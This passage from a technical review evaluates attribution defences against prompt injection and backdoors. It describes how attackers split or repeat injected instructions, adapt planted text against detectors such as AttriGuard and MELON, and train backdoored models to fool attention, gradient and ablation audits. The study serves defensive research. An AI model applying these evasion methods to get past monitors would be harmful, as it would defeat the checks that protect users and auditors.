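Attackers can also split an attack across several texts. Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on pairs of planted texts meant to work only together. In the version with false facts, one text gave a true account and a false account from different sources, and the other told the model which source to believe. AttnTrace and TracLLM each returned five passages.

| Method | Recall, instructions | Recall, false facts | Seconds, instructions | Seconds, false facts |
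| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TracLLM | 0.98 | 0.91 | 389 | 150 |
| AttnTrace | 0.98 | 0.99 | 21 | 9 |

Precision was between 0.37 and 0.43, which is close to the maximum when two texts are hostile and the method must return five. TracLLM deals with cooperating texts by testing combinations of passages. AttnTrace doesn't, but it can still find both texts if the response draws on both. A 40% sample contains both members of a given pair only about 16% of the time, but one text can receive attention even when its partner is missing. This is because AttnTrace keeps the original response and measures attention to the passages in each sample, rather than having the model answer again.

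In a harder test, Wang and colleagues split each instruction into four parts and scattered them through long documents. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, and AttnTrace used Llama-3.1-8B as a surrogate.

| Documents | Precision and recall, five passages returned | Precision and recall, ten passages returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue | 0.78 and 0.87 | 0.44 and 0.98 |
| Long stories | 0.84 and 0.77 | 0.45 and 0.88 |
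| Meeting transcripts | 0.81 and 0.85 | 0.45 and 0.98 |

RAGOrigin matched AttnTrace on repeated instructions, but its recall here was only 0.28 to 0.37 because it scores each text separately and gives low scores to parts that mean little by themselves.

Current models mostly resisted the divided instructions, so for this test Wang and colleagues removed the user's own instruction from the prompt, leaving GPT-4o-mini with no legitimate task to compete with the attacker's. The results show that dividing an instruction does not hide it from AttnTrace. However, they did not optimise the four parts to draw less attention, so it is unknown what would happen if an attacker combined division with the earlier search for low attention.

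Dividing and repeating text affect an investigation differently. If an attack needs all four parts, an investigator can stop it by finding and deleting any one of them, so a recall of 0.77 may be more than enough. The investigator needs the other three only to reconstruct what the attacker wrote. If the attacker plants four complete copies, the investigator has to find and delete all four. An attacker who controls every passage in the context leaves no clean text to separate from the hostile text. Wang and colleagues note that AttnTrace could then only rank the passages by importance.

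For each of 30 products, Jia and colleagues split an injected prompt across three consecutive fake reviews and mixed them with seven real ones. Two versions of the attack caused a model to describe 30% and 57% of the products as poor quality in its summaries. A detector applied to each review separately missed 32% of the fake reviews in the first version and 64% in the second, and wrongly flagged 44% and 68% of the real ones. PromptLocate, which applied the same detector to longer stretches of text, missed 2% and 4% of the fake reviews and flagged at most 1% of the real ones. The test does not show how well PromptLocate would work if real reviews separated the fake ones.

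### Attacks on each step of PromptLocate

PromptLocate splits a text into segments, uses a trained detector to find the injected instructions, and then looks for the attacker's data. Jia and colleagues designed eight adaptive attacks, each aimed at one of these steps. They assumed the text was already known to be contaminated. The overlap in the table is the ROUGE-L score, as before. The last two columns give the model's score on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1, before and after the marked text was removed.

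| Step under attack | Aim of the attack | Overlap | Attacker's task, before | Attacker's task, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary attack, for comparison | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Splitting | Make the position unpredictable | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Splitting | Mix two injections with clean text | 0.94 | 0.20 and 0.37 | 0.08 and 0.03 |
| Splitting | Break the injection into small segments | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
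| Splitting | Merge the injection with clean text | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Finding instructions | Fool the detector by changing the lead-in | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Finding instructions | Fool the detector by also changing the instruction | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Finding data | Reverse the usual order of instruction and data | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Finding data | Mix clean text into the attacker's data | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

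None of the attacks hid much of the injection, and all were less effective than the ordinary attack. Two reached only 0.14, little more than the 0.07 that remained after removal. Part of that 0.07 is chance, because a wrong answer to the user's task can happen to be the right answer to the attacker's. The attacks on the last step were the most useful to an attacker because they lowered the overlap the most and kept much of their effect.

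Some steps also matter more in the adaptive tests than against ordinary attacks. When the injection appeared at an unpredictable position, splitting the text by sentences instead of by similarity lowered the overlap from 0.92 to 0.83, while the same change made little difference against the ordinary attack.

PromptLocate does not use the model's response, so its success does not show that attribution is robust. It relies on a detector trained partly on attacks designed to fool it, and on the assumption that planted text disrupts the text around it. Each of the eight attacks targeted only one of PromptLocate's three steps, so an attack on all three might do better.

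### Hiding the cause of a tool call

In an agent, the attacker has to cause a particular tool call and make it appear to come from the user's request. Kim and colleagues consider whether an attacker could evade CausalArmor by spreading the influence across several tool results, so that none of them scores higher than the request. They argue that this is difficult because an attack normally has a "causal bottleneck", one piece of text that turns everything before it into an immediate command.

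Their evidence is a set of case studies from AgentDojo. In the examples they give, the agent takes several steps, but the planted text contains a complete instruction. These cases show that a multi-step attack can leave a strong trace at the moment of the harmful call, but they do not test an instruction deliberately split across several tool results.

Repetition is a bigger problem for leave-one-out scores than division. In the earlier example of two interchangeable spans, deleting one lowered the probability of the bad response only from 0.90 to 0.88, a drop of about 0.02 nats in log-probability. If the spans were planted emails and deleting the user's request lowered the log-probability by 0.4 nats, CausalArmor's default rule would flag neither email.

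Removing all the tool results at once would reveal the effect and take only one more forward pass. But the effect would be just as large for an honest bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. Kim and colleagues suggest testing groups of spans in future work, and those tests would have to avoid such false alarms.

CausalArmor's strong result in DoomArena does not rule out an attacker that steers the model and still escapes attribution. Kim and colleagues describe an attacker that adapts to the conversation, not one that optimises its text against the attribution scores. The attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also weaker than the agent.

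In a more demanding test, He and colleagues attacked AttriGuard on 61 cases from AgentDojo. The attacker had a description of the defence, saw which calls it blocked, and used a language model to revise the planted text after each attempt.

| Agent | Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive, up to 200 attempts | Adaptive, up to 500 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0% | 82% | 90% |
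| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PIGuard | 5% | 52% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 0% | 30% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PIGuard | 0% | 56% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | PromptArmor | 0% | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign | 2% | 25% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0% | 10% | not tested |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections. The defences look almost equally good against fixed attacks and differ clearly only in the adaptive test.

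MELON's result is the most relevant to attribution. Like AttriGuard, MELON runs the agent a second time with a changed input. It stopped every fixed attack on these cases, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 50 of 61, and in 55 when the attacker had more attempts. Running the agent twice is therefore not enough, and it matters which part of the input changes. MELON does not flag an attack if the injected action disappears when the user's request is removed, whereas AttriGuard keeps the request in both runs.

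Four attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with Gemini and six with Llama. The sample is small, so the true success rate for Gemini could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. He and colleagues also used a stricter setting than in their main experiments. In a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, this setting reduced the share of clean tasks completed from 71% to 68%. Some attacks tried to influence the language model that weakens the commands, but none succeeded that way. He and colleagues think this model is harder to hijack because it has a narrow task and reads less text.

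All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. An agent might reasonably do this to gather more information for the user, so the planted text only had to mention that the site existed, without a command to visit it. AttriGuard's weakened version of the text kept that fact, and the agent proposed the same visit in both runs.

He and colleagues regard these cases as ambiguous because the user's task could plausibly include such a visit. Removing the address would still have prevented the visit, since the agent could not have gone to an address it had never seen, but AttriGuard does not remove facts. A leave-one-out test would give the planted text a high score, but CausalArmor normally treats searching and reading as low-stakes actions and would not run the test. More attempts did not help the attacker against AttriGuard, which suggests that its weakness depends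 more on the attacker's aim than on the wording of the planted text. Attackers have the best chance when they want something close to the user's task.

### When the attacker trains the model

A backdoor attacker has more power than someone who injects instructions, because whoever trains a model can also shape the signals that attribution methods use. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already trained networks that made similar predictions with different attention weights. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020) did this to deceive people. It trained text classifiers to give little attention to certain words while still relying on them. One classifier relied on gender, and people who saw its attention weights did not realise this.

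Gradients can mislead for a mathematical reason. They measure slopes, and a function can have steep slopes without changing much. Suppose a model's output is f(x), and an attacker adds a small ripple:

g(x) = f(x) + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The output changes by at most 0.01, but the gradient can change by up to 10, enough to obscure the slope of *f*. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) applied a similar idea to language models. It combined a model with a second network that dominated the gradients but had almost no effect on the predictions, so gradient scores could highlight irrelevant words.

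Integrated gradients offer some protection in this example. The ripple contributes at most 0.01 to the exact integral, because the scores must add up to the change in output. But an approximation with only a few steps might sample the ripple at its steepest points and be badly wrong.

Even ablation can fail if the model can distinguish test inputs from real ones. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) built classifiers that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs that these two popular explanation methods create. A backdoored language model might similarly learn to behave normally when its input contains mask tokens or broken sentences. An auditor can make this harder by replacing a suspicious span with ordinary text of the same kind and checking whether several replacements give the same result.

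In a backdoor audit, normal-looking attention or gradient scores are therefore weak evidence that a word is harmless. AttDef and X-GRAAD worked on classifiers that had not been trained to evade them, and their results may not carry over to a model whose trainer expected an audit. A clean surrogate does not solve this problem, because only the backdoored model's weights link the trigger to the bad response. The surrogate would probably assign the response a low probability with or without the trigger.

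An attacker cannot train a model to behave the same with and without the trigger, because the backdoor would then be useless. But the attacker can train the backdoor to depend on many words of a long trigger, so that no single word matters much. Some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested came close to this, even though they weren't trained to hide their triggers. In such cases, the auditor has to replace longer stretches of text and generate new responses.

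The same distinction applies when an auditor has no triggered prompt and must search for candidate triggers. An attacker could train the model to disguise the attention that the Microsoft scanner measures. The two parts of the scanner's score that use output probabilities are harder to disguise, because a trigger that forces a fixed response has to change those probabilities.
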